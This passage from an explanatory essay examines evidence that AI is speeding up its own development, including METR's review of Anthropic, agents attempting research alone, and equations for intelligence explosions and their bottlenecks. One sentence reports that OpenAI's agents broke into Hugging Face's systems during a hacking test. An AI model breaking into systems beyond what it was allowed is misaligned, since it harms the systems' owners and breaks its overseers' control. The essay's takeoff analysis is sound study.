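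Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant and that it rarely worked entirely on its own. Its help still seems to have made a considerable difference. AI can speed up its own development while people remain in charge of every project, whereas Markoff imagined machines that design in place of people.

Staff estimates were much higher than METR's. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. Someone who writes code 12 times as fast may spend the time saved waiting for an experiment to finish.

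METR's assessment is the best independent evidence available, but readers can check little of it. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would help others go faster too. He also said METR had concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

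Anthropic may have publicly understated how much its AI development has accelerated. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the company's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

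### Giving agents a whole research question

The strongest example of an agent doing research by itself also comes from Anthropic. In April 2026 the company published the results of asking a group of Claude agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured how much of the gap they could close between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

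The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed the experiments and shared their findings with one another. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so an agent could always tell whether an idea had helped. The result also did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

Kirgis and colleagues studied how an agent does research when it has no score to improve. They gave an agent the central questions of two good research papers that were not yet public, and asked each paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not look up the answers or remember them from training, and the graders had spent months on the same questions. One paper, from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas that language models adopt. The other, from the University of Toronto, was about detecting when a table of data differs from the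 data that a model can handle.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each agent six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, credit for graphics processors and full web access. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing set-up, including four rented machines that kept crashing because they lacked a system directory. In a survey beforehand, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about likely failures expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. People intervened only to patch a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft.

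But the original authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 and the Toronto paper 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, often close to the authors' own, but abandoned them after weak tests on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The Toronto agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, one of the Toronto authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

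The agents' own reviews identified many of the same faults. The reviewing agent never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of self-review. The writing agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed to rethink the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. But they were honest about their results and dropped attractive claims that the data did not support. The graders also found a few minor results interesting.

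Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own methods. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software and saw nearly all the same failures. However, both models are older than the ones METR studied inside Anthropic, so the results may not hold for newer systems.

Anthropic has some evidence that Claude's research judgement is improving. It chose 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude models everything up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, acting as judge, could see how each session ended. It preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's in 51 per cent of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a good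 choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

How much this weakness matters depends on what kind of research improves AI. Anthropic argues that major ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says Claude does this well. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies depends on open-ended questions like theirs. If Anthropic is right, agents that would fail as independent scientists could still do most of the work of improving AI. METR found faster progress with AI working mainly as an assistant, which supports that view for now.

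### Has recursive self-improvement begun?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. A post on the Korean PyTorch forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), describes this as one of his two reasons for wanting companies to slow down. The other was that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability.

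Three months earlier, Anthropic had written of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." The June article used the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without people. Amodei's claim is plausible only in a looser sense of the term, in which people take part in every round of improvement.

The evidence supports Amodei's claim, in the looser sense, at Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code and METR attributes most of the recent acceleration to AI. There is less evidence for the rest of the industry. OpenAI's claim to have an automated research intern rests on its own assessment, and AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving at Google is real but small. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when METR published its findings, so it had a commercial reason to want people to believe that its models speed up its research. However, Amodei used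 the claim to argue for a slowdown, which is not an obvious way to attract investors.

Markoff's Singularitarians expected machines to design better computers and robots faster than people can. Some parts of that description are now true:

| Work | What machines do | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nearly all detailed layout; complete designs for basic processors | Choose the architecture and targets, approve the design, run the factories |
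| Software | Most new code at Anthropic; optimise code far faster than people | Set goals, direct the work and share the reviewing |
| AI research | Run well-specified experiments; lead about a quarter of the work at Anthropic | Choose the questions, judge open-ended results, approve projects |
| Robots | No comparable evidence | Most of the design, as far as anyone has shown |

The claim that machines design faster is the easiest to defend, at least when people have stated the problem clearly and a computer can check the answer. The claim that their designs are better holds for particular pieces of code and perhaps for some chip layouts. No machine has designed a whole computer that improves on the best human-led designs.

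However good a chip design is, a factory takes about three months to make a batch of advanced chips. An AI agent can test thousands of versions of a program in that time, so for now the loop of machines designing better machines runs much faster in software than in hardware.

People have automated a great deal of the design work needed for further hardware improvement, so the failure of automation that Vinge described has not happened. But they did much of this with layout tools that work without any understanding of what a chip is for, so it is weaker evidence for a Singularity than he probably expected.

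## Under what assumptions does design by machines speed up progress?

Machines could take over all design work without progress accelerating. If each generation of machines takes the same time to design and is better than the last by the same proportion, progress continues at a steady rate. It accelerates only if the generations get shorter or the proportional improvements get bigger.

Suppose each new design doubles the ability of the one before, and the first takes 24 months. The table shows four ways the length of later generations could change.

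| Length of each generation | First four, in months | Time for ten generations | Time for endless generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 24, 24, 24, 24 | 240 months | No finite time |
| Nine-tenths of the one before | 24, 21.6, 19.4, 17.5 | 156 months | 240 months |
| Half of the one before | 24, 12, 6, 3 | Just under 48 months | 48 months |
| 24 months divided by the generation number | 24, 12, 8, 6 | 70 months | No finite time |

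With equal generations, ability keeps doubling every 24 months. This exponential growth does not count as acceleration here, because ability grows by the same percentage each year.

If each generation takes half or nine-tenths as long as the last, infinitely many generations fit into a finite time. Ability passes every finite level before month 48 if the ratio is half, or before month 240 if it is nine-tenths. Mathematicians call such a point a singularity. Kurzweil illustrates it with the function 1/x, which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

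If each generation takes 24 months divided by its number in the sequence, the generations get shorter, approaching zero, but their total length still grows without limit. Growth can therefore keep accelerating forever while ability stays finite at every date, so there is no mathematical singularity.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. In the halving series, the twentieth generation would take about two minutes. Vinge (2005) told a conference that a singularity is a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term found in the literature, including infinite progress in finite time. Sandberg thought few people, if any, considered that plausible, with the possible exception of the physicist Frank Tipler, in whose theory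 a collapsing universe reaches an infinite amount of information.

An equation with a singularity can still describe growth well for a while. A 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. It belongs to a family of curves that fitted the historical record well until about 1970. In October 2026, *The Singularity Has a Distribution* noted that the population was still finite a month before the predicted date.

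### Solomonoff's infinity point

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, worked out what would happen once machines as capable as human scientists could join in computer science. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and let x be the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI. His two equations are:

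dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

The first means that the community grows as fast as the money can buy artificial researchers. The second means that a larger community lowers the price of computing faster. Solomonoff assumed that the original community doubled computing power per dollar every four years, which sets A at (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once machines have doubled the size of the community, computing power per dollar takes two years to double.

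To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = A · c · x. By the first, x equals (dc/dt)/R, so dx/dt = (A/R) · c · dc/dt. Integrating from the starting values gives x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/2R, and putting this back into the first equation gives:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

The square of c produces the singularity. A bigger community lowers prices, and lower prices make the community bigger still, so for any positive spending c becomes infinite at a finite date. Solomonoff called this the "infinity point". R = 1 means that a year's spending at the starting price would buy as much capacity as the whole human community. He put the infinity point at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01, so spending a hundredth as much makes the wait less than five times as long. Direct integration gives figures about a tenth of a year lower.

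Most of the growth comes late. With R = 0.1, the community takes 5.3 years to double, 9.8 years to reach ten times its original size and 10.9 years to reach a hundred times. Solomonoff thought a hundredfold increase was very likely, but infinity was "a bit high". A community a hundred times larger might do a century of science in a year. He asked readers to imagine relativity, cars, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear weapons and computers all arriving within twelve months.

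Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid as the date approaches. Their weak point is the assumption that A is constant, which means that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate at which computers improve, however much has already been discovered. Solomonoff knew that earlier gains had depended on radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For undiscovered technologies, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

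### Moravec's equations

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, used only two quantities, world knowledge W and computer power V. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer power by the same factor, and chose his units so that

V = exp(W)

where exp(W) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power W. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computer power.

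Moravec then supposed that computers do all the research, at a rate proportional to their power, so that dW/dt = V = exp(W). Rearranging gives exp(−W) dW = dt. Integrating, with t = 0 as the time of the singularity, gives exp(−W) = −t, so V = −1/t. Time is negative before the singularity, so V is 1/4 at t = −4, 1/2 at t = −2 and 1 at t = −1. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the series that ends at 48 months.

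In the version he considered most realistic, people keep working at their old pace while computers contribute more and more. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Early on, V is tiny, people do nearly all the research, and the curve is almost indistinguishable from Moore's law. If computer power normally doubles every two years, it would be less than 1 per cent above the Moore's law curve fourteen years before the singularity, and 55 per cent above it three years before. A long record of steady growth is therefore equally poor evidence for and against a coming singularity.

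Moravec admitted that it was "surely too optimistic" to assume that computing power V grows exponentially with knowledge W, or V = exp(W). A better sorting algorithm and a better circuit may multiply each other's benefits, but much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through more knowledge takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions. V = exp(√W) still produced a singularity, while V = W produced only exponential growth. But if the power of each computer and the number of computers both rise in proportion to knowledge, total power is V = W², which also produces a singularity.

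This surprised him, and Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked for the boundary. He wrote an exponent slightly above 1 as (n + 1)/n and started x at 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), which gives x = (n/(n − t))^n

The singularity comes at t = n, so an exponent of 2 puts it at t = 1 and an exponent of 1.01 puts it at t = 100. Any exponent above 1 eventually produces a singularity.

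Some curves rise faster than any exponential without a singularity. Moravec found that dx/dt = x(1 + log x) gives x = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential, whose exponent also grows exponentially. This curve is finite at every date. If we square the factor in brackets, the solution becomes exp(t/(1 − t)), which reaches infinity at t = 1.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives a general test for a singularity. If ability A grows at a rate f(A), a small gain dA takes a time dA/f(A). There is a singularity if and only if these times, added up from the starting level to infinity, have a finite total. This is the same as adding up the lengths of the generations in the table, but with very small steps.

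Economists usually model growth with a power of A. In these models, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity, so double exponential growth looks like an unusual case between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord replies that it looks unusual only because economists assume that the equation uses a power, and that nobody knows whether it does.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

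In *What's Your Law?*, Kurzweil (2004) presents his law of accelerating returns as a rule about both biological and technological evolution. Each stage produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so progress speeds up.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil first assumes that computer power V is proportional to knowledge W, so V = c₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computer power, so dW/dt = c₂V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. At this stage, machines help to design better machines, but knowledge grows exponentially at a constant percentage rate.

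To get a rising growth rate, he adds the resources that society devotes to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially: N = c₃ · e^(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to both computer power and resources:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃ · e^(c₄t) · W

The percentage growth rate of W rises exponentially, so W follows a double exponential. The acceleration comes from N, which grows on a fixed schedule that does not depend on knowledge.

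Sandberg saw no reason for the fixed schedule. If resources also responded to knowledge, because better technology made the economy richer, the equations would give a finite-time singularity. In the book's main text, Kurzweil himself says that resources increase because technology becomes more cost-effective, which is the feedback that his equation leaves out.

He also derived a double exponential from the value of networks. If a network of n people is worth n · log(n), and knowledge gains value in the same way, then dW/dt = W + W · ln(W). This is Moravec's equation from 2003. The appendix gives the solution as exp(e^t), which should be exp(e^t − 1).

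Kurzweil rejected equations in which knowledge grows at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1. He found the infinite knowledge they predict hard to imagine in a universe with apparently finite matter and energy, and he thought past trends fitted a double exponential. But finite resources would eventually stop a double exponential too, so his choice of it for the next few decades depends on the trends alone.

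### The objection from economics

Critics objected to Moravec's equations almost at once. Hal Finney wrote that knowledge could not keep growing in proportion to total computing power, because returns would diminish and ever more computers and people would be hard to coordinate. In the same online discussion, the economist Robin Hanson (1999) replied in *Re: Hans Moravec* that such exercises tried to "reinvent fifty years of economic research". He argued that anyone can write down equations with or without singularities, and that the best guide to the right ones is how well they explain past growth.

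Hanson suggested multiplying the factors that contribute to growth, such as capital, technology and population, each raised to a power below 1. Increasing one factor alone then brings diminishing returns, but increasing all of them together brings increasing returns if the powers add up to more than 1. With two factors, each raised to the power 0.6, doubling one increases the result by 52 per cent, and doubling both increases it by 130 per cent. When machines start to do research, the question is whether that change is enough to move the whole economy from diminishing to increasing returns.

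This was a fair criticism of equations chosen mainly for their simplicity, but Sandberg noticed that economists' published growth models also tended to exclude explosive growth as unrealistic. One pair of economists considered a model plausible only if knowledge could not become infinite in finite time. Every model stops applying somewhere, so a prediction of infinite knowledge is a poor reason to reject one. When Sandberg left the condition out, he found that even slightly increasing returns tended to produce radical growth.

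The history of population growth gives some support to advocates of explosive growth. The economist Michael Kremer assumed that more people have more ideas, and that better technology feeds more people. Under these assumptions, population grows in proportion to its own square, and the model has a singularity, a finite date at which population becomes infinite. Over most of the last million years, the growth rate of population did rise roughly in line with its size. The pattern broke down in the twentieth century, but machines, unlike people, might be copied. Sandberg concluded that very rapid growth would probably follow if engineers could copy skilled minds cheaply.

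### When returns to research exceed 1

Recent models start from growth economics, as Hanson wanted. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for technology A and research effort L:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from more research effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice the progress, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, the effect Thorstad illustrates with a fishing pond.

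To apply the equation to AI, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computer hardware, C, and that A is the efficiency of its software. Doubling A lets the same hardware run twice as many artificial researchers, so L = C · A. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Each time A doubles, the larger workforce multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and the harder problems divide it by 2^β. Growth accelerates only if the workforce effect is stronger, so r = λ/β must exceed 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues call r the "returns to research effort" in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). The table illustrates this for a first doubling that takes 12 months.

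| λ | β | r | Successive doubling times, in months | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | Singularity after about 41 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | The same absolute gain every month |

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* defines r as the number of times technology doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. With r = 2, technology doubles twice, and with r = 0.5 it improves by only about 41 per cent.

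*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same condition and calls the result a "software-only singularity" because the hardware does not change. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, with substantial uncertainty. They treat the infinity as the point where their model fails.

Progress can still speed up a great deal when r is below 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* separates the initial speed-up, when AI takes over the research, from what happens afterwards. In the last row of the table, if automation at first makes research ten times faster, the doubling times become 1.2, 2.4, 4.8 and 9.6 months. Software then becomes 16 times more efficient in 18 months, compared with less than three times at the old steady pace of one doubling a year. For about six years, software stays more efficient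 than it would have been at the old pace, though progress slows the whole time. Markoff's "vast acceleration" could therefore happen as a single jump, without an intelligence explosion.

The condition also depends on what A measures. Ord points out that if A is efficiency, the model describes more artificial workers of the same quality, so it is a model of a "labour explosion". He regards this as a lower limit on what might happen, since AI could also do research on making itself more intelligent. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates the returns to efficiency from the returns to capability and derives a stricter condition, that both must exceed 1 for there to be an explosion.

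Another assumption is that extra artificial researchers remain useful without more hardware for experiments. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), if research labour cannot readily replace computing power, better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, human researchers could cause an explosion without AI.

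### The time between generations

All these equations treat improvement as continuous, as if an AI could use each discovery immediately. Real systems improve in steps. Ord calls the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes the generation time, and argues that modellers have neglected it.

If the generation time has a minimum, a singularity is impossible however large the improvements become, because only a limited number of generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. If the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough, even small fixed improvements can add up to a singularity.

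Suppose that in the halving series no generation can take less than a month, perhaps because training a new model takes that long. The first five generations take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, each generation takes a month, so ability grows exponentially at a steady rate, doubling every month and increasing about 4,000-fold in a year. The minimum rules out the singularity, but growth this fast could still produce almost anything that Singularitarians have predicted.

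Recent writers such as Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because the loop runs much faster there than in hardware. Moravec's and Kurzweil's equations were about computing power. Because much of that power comes from hardware, a continuous equation suits it less well than it suits software.

### Cognitive reinvestment and the speed of takeoff

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, thought that models of general economic growth missed what Good had described. A model of an economy full of copied human minds might have output doubling every few months, but it contains nothing smarter than a person. He proposed studying "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI reinvests when it uses the results of its intellectual work to get a larger, faster or better-designed mind, then does more work with that mind. The returns are how much it gains relative to the work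 it invested.

He illustrated this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The number k was the average number of neutrons that eventually resulted from each neutron causing a fission. Below 1 the reaction died away, and above 1 it sustained itself. Yudkowsky described three possibilities for AI:

- **Fizzle (k below 1):** Returns are far smaller than the investment. If 1,000 units of work yield only the natural logarithm of 1,000, or 6.908 units, reinvesting them raises the yield to just 6.915.
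- **Combustion (k slightly above 1):** AI gradually joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth rises to a faster but manageable rate.
- **Explosion (k well above 1, with fast reinvestment):** An AI rewrites its software or acquires more computers, and improves greatly before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue for an intelligence explosion. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before, so better minds did not seem to become drastically harder to produce. He called this summary incredibly oversimplified. The argument is also at best indirect evidence about β, because the minds that natural selection produced did not design their successors.

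The reactor's k is different from r. Any constant k above 1 gives steady exponential growth, including the value of about 2.3 that he gives for a nuclear explosion. A bomb can explode without a rising growth rate because its generations are extremely short and each multiplies the neutrons substantially. An intelligence explosion might not need a rising growth rate either.

The shape of the growth curve doesn't determine how suddenly the change would come. Vinge distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and whose beginning and end people might dispute, from a hard takeoff, which takes perhaps less than 100 hours. If machine ability doubled every five hours, it would grow about a millionfold in 100 hours, even though its growth rate stayed constant. Solomonoff's equations lead to a singularity but can take eleven years to reach it. Vinge placed Kurzweil and Moravec among the writers who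 expected a soft takeoff. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff, which he compared to a natural disaster.

Vinge also thought that a hard takeoff might come without obvious warning. Fermi's reactor shows how that could happen. His team pulled out a neutron-absorbing rod a little at a time, and each time the reaction rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, which was twelve inches, Fermi announced that this time the reaction would keep rising, and it did. The earlier readings alone would have suggested another plateau, but he had calculated k from what he knew about uranium and neutrons. Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody understands minds well enough to do the same calculation for AI.

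## What could slow the process down?

Economists who have studied the long record of human research have found that each improvement tends to take more effort than the one before. Machine researchers might meet the same difficulty, though nobody has measured machine research well enough to predict this. They could also run short of chips for experiments, have to wait for slow physical work, or approach the physical limits of computation.

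### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the percentage growth that each researcher adds. If research productivity stayed constant, a fixed number of researchers could keep a technology growing at the same percentage rate forever.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law. The density of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for nearly half a century, or roughly 35 per cent growth a year. By the time of the study, each doubling needed more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity had fallen by an average of 6.8 per cent a year. It fell by about 5 per cent a year in research on crop yields, and at a similar rate in research on reducing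 deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms studied.

New fields have opened as old ones were exhausted, as when electric power followed steam and semiconductors came later, but they have not been enough to maintain research productivity in the American economy. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s while growth was level or declining, and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. These figures cover the whole economy, so they include the new fields.

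Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary, questioned whether every doubling of chip density should take the same effort. Chips had become about 32 million times denser since 1970, so doubling their density again is a much bigger step than doubling the original density. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, writing that a more accurate title for their paper might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The effort needed for each doubling is the right measure for assessing a forecast of faster-than-exponential growth.

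Moore's law is nevertheless an encouraging case for Singularitarians. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when growth is steady, the return to research, r, equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year and research effort by about 6.8 per cent, so r was about 5. In the American economy as a whole, research effort grew by 4.3 per cent a year, so if productivity grew by 1 or 2 per cent, r was only about a quarter to a half. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but if the research workforce had grown in proportion to the technology, progress would have sped up in chips and slowed down in the wider economy.

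The comparison is rough because Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower if only the researchers multiply. Denser chips also don't turn into extra researchers by themselves. Still, the historical record does not support the claim that falling research productivity alone rules out an explosion. Whether it does depends on how fast productivity falls, which cannot be determined from Thorstad's fishing pond analogy.

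### Estimates of r for AI software

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9. These come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), in which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for each field is above the threshold of 1, but the 90 per cent intervals are wide: 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of these intervals extend below 1, so the data for those fields are compatible with progress that fades.

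Chan and colleagues used the central estimates to calculate how fast software would improve if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed progress. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling of software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. They assumed that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long training efficiency takes to double. Progress would then be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

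Those figures rest on poor data. To measure research effort, Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. Depending on how widely a field is defined, that count can miss people in neighbouring fields whose work helped, or include people whose work did not. To measure progress, they used training efficiency, which is how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard. But the number of artificial researchers a company can run depends on how much computing it takes to run a model, and nobody knows whether r is the same for running models as for training them.

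Computing power was also growing very fast during the years that the estimates of r cover. The transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but rather small ones in little runs, so some of the apparent improvement in software may have depended on the extra chips. That would make the estimates too high. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements that developers make after a model's initial training, and they treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, even though a great many mediocre researchers may never do what one genius does. These omissions would make the estimates too low.

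Economists have tested these equations only against growth of a few per cent a year, and nobody has checked whether they hold when the workforce grows a hundredfold in months.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's model for Forethought (2025) allows for uncertainty about r, the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of efficiency. They estimated about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one. They describe this as an intermediate view, between people who expect no explosion and people who expect an extremely fast one, and they say that guesswork and subjective judgement strongly influence the result.

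An experiment by METR bears more directly on whether machines run out of ideas. Volunteers compete to train NanoGPT, a small language model, to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made the training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimated that each further 1 per cent improvement takes people about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500. It then gave six AI models the code from a late stage of the contest and let each spend up to $10,000.

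The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, much sooner than people's does. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to picking apples, where an agent quickly takes the fruit within reach and then finds very little more. The data on the agents come from a single run, and a better model may find more improvements before its progress levels off. But if this pattern holds, adding more copies of the same agent will help much less than it does in the equations.

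### Can better researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Machine researchers need chips to run on, but chips may not be scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks lasting up to eight hours, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run. If that is a day's work, OpenAI has enough chips for about 20 million artificial researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for uncertainty. The estimate assumes that models as good as human experts will need no more computing power than today's.

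The AI researchers also need chips for their experiments. An idea for training a model is usually worth little until somebody has trained a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Twenty million AI researchers would have to share whatever computing was left after the company had used some to run them.

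Economists ask whether researchers and computing power are substitutes or complements. Suppose a company has 100 times as many researchers and no more chips. If its output is proportional to the square root of researchers multiplied by computing power, output rises tenfold. If every result needs a fixed amount of computing and the chips were already busy, output doesn't rise. Both assumptions are consistent with research needing people and machines, but they lead to opposite conclusions about whether an intelligence explosion would happen.

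*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* examined whether computing and labour are substitutes by looking at how readily AI companies replaced one with the other as their relative price changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, since they depend on how large useful experiments must be. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not help in that case, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and full training runs by the same proportion, leaving the ratio between them unchanged.

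There is some reason to think that experiments do have to grow. In work that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that algorithms for initial training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. A small experiment can therefore miss an idea that matters a great deal in a large one. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version in which capability C depends on the quality of algorithms A and training computing T:

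C = min(A, T) · T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising only A to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing to use the better algorithms. Raising T to 100 as well takes capability to 10,000. So machines might discover many excellent algorithms but have to wait for somebody to build the data centres to use them.

Those who expect an explosion reply that researchers can already predict the results of large training runs from much smaller ones, and that artificial researchers could get better at it. The bias towards large scale may also exist because companies expected to have far more chips every year, and so had little reason to develop algorithms that would work well without them. With a fixed stock of chips, machines would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

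Better judgement saves computing too. If one experiment in ten succeeds, a better researcher who raised that to one in two would get five times as many successes from the same chips. The most that better choices could produce is ten times as many, when every experiment succeeds. Earlier tests of research judgement found that agents abandoned promising ideas after weak experiments, so current systems may waste more computing than people do.

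In practice, the stock of chips grows. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips, and the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as an additional feedback loop, which could make the whole system accelerate even if the software loop alone would not. But this loop is slower because it depends on manufacturing and construction.

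Training data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers already reduce their reliance on such text by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that pass a check. This method suits AI research well, because an agent can change a training program and test whether it runs faster. It suits biology much less, because checking a result may require growing cells.

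### Steps that stay slow

Suppose machines do 90 days of a 100-day project 20 times faster, so that work takes 4.5 days. The other 10 days of work take as long as before, so the whole project takes 14.5 days, which is about 6.9 times faster. Even if the machines' work took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never run more than 10 times faster.

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of dividing a calculation among many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

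| Share of the work that speeds up | Whole project, if that share runs 20 times faster | Whole project, if it runs 1,000 times faster | Most the project can ever speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 6.9 times | 9.9 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 16.8 times | 91 times | 100 times |

Making the machines' share of the work fifty times faster speeds up the whole project more than fivefold in the bottom row, but makes almost no difference in the top row. When machines are already fast, the amount of work that remains slow matters far more than any further gain in their speed.

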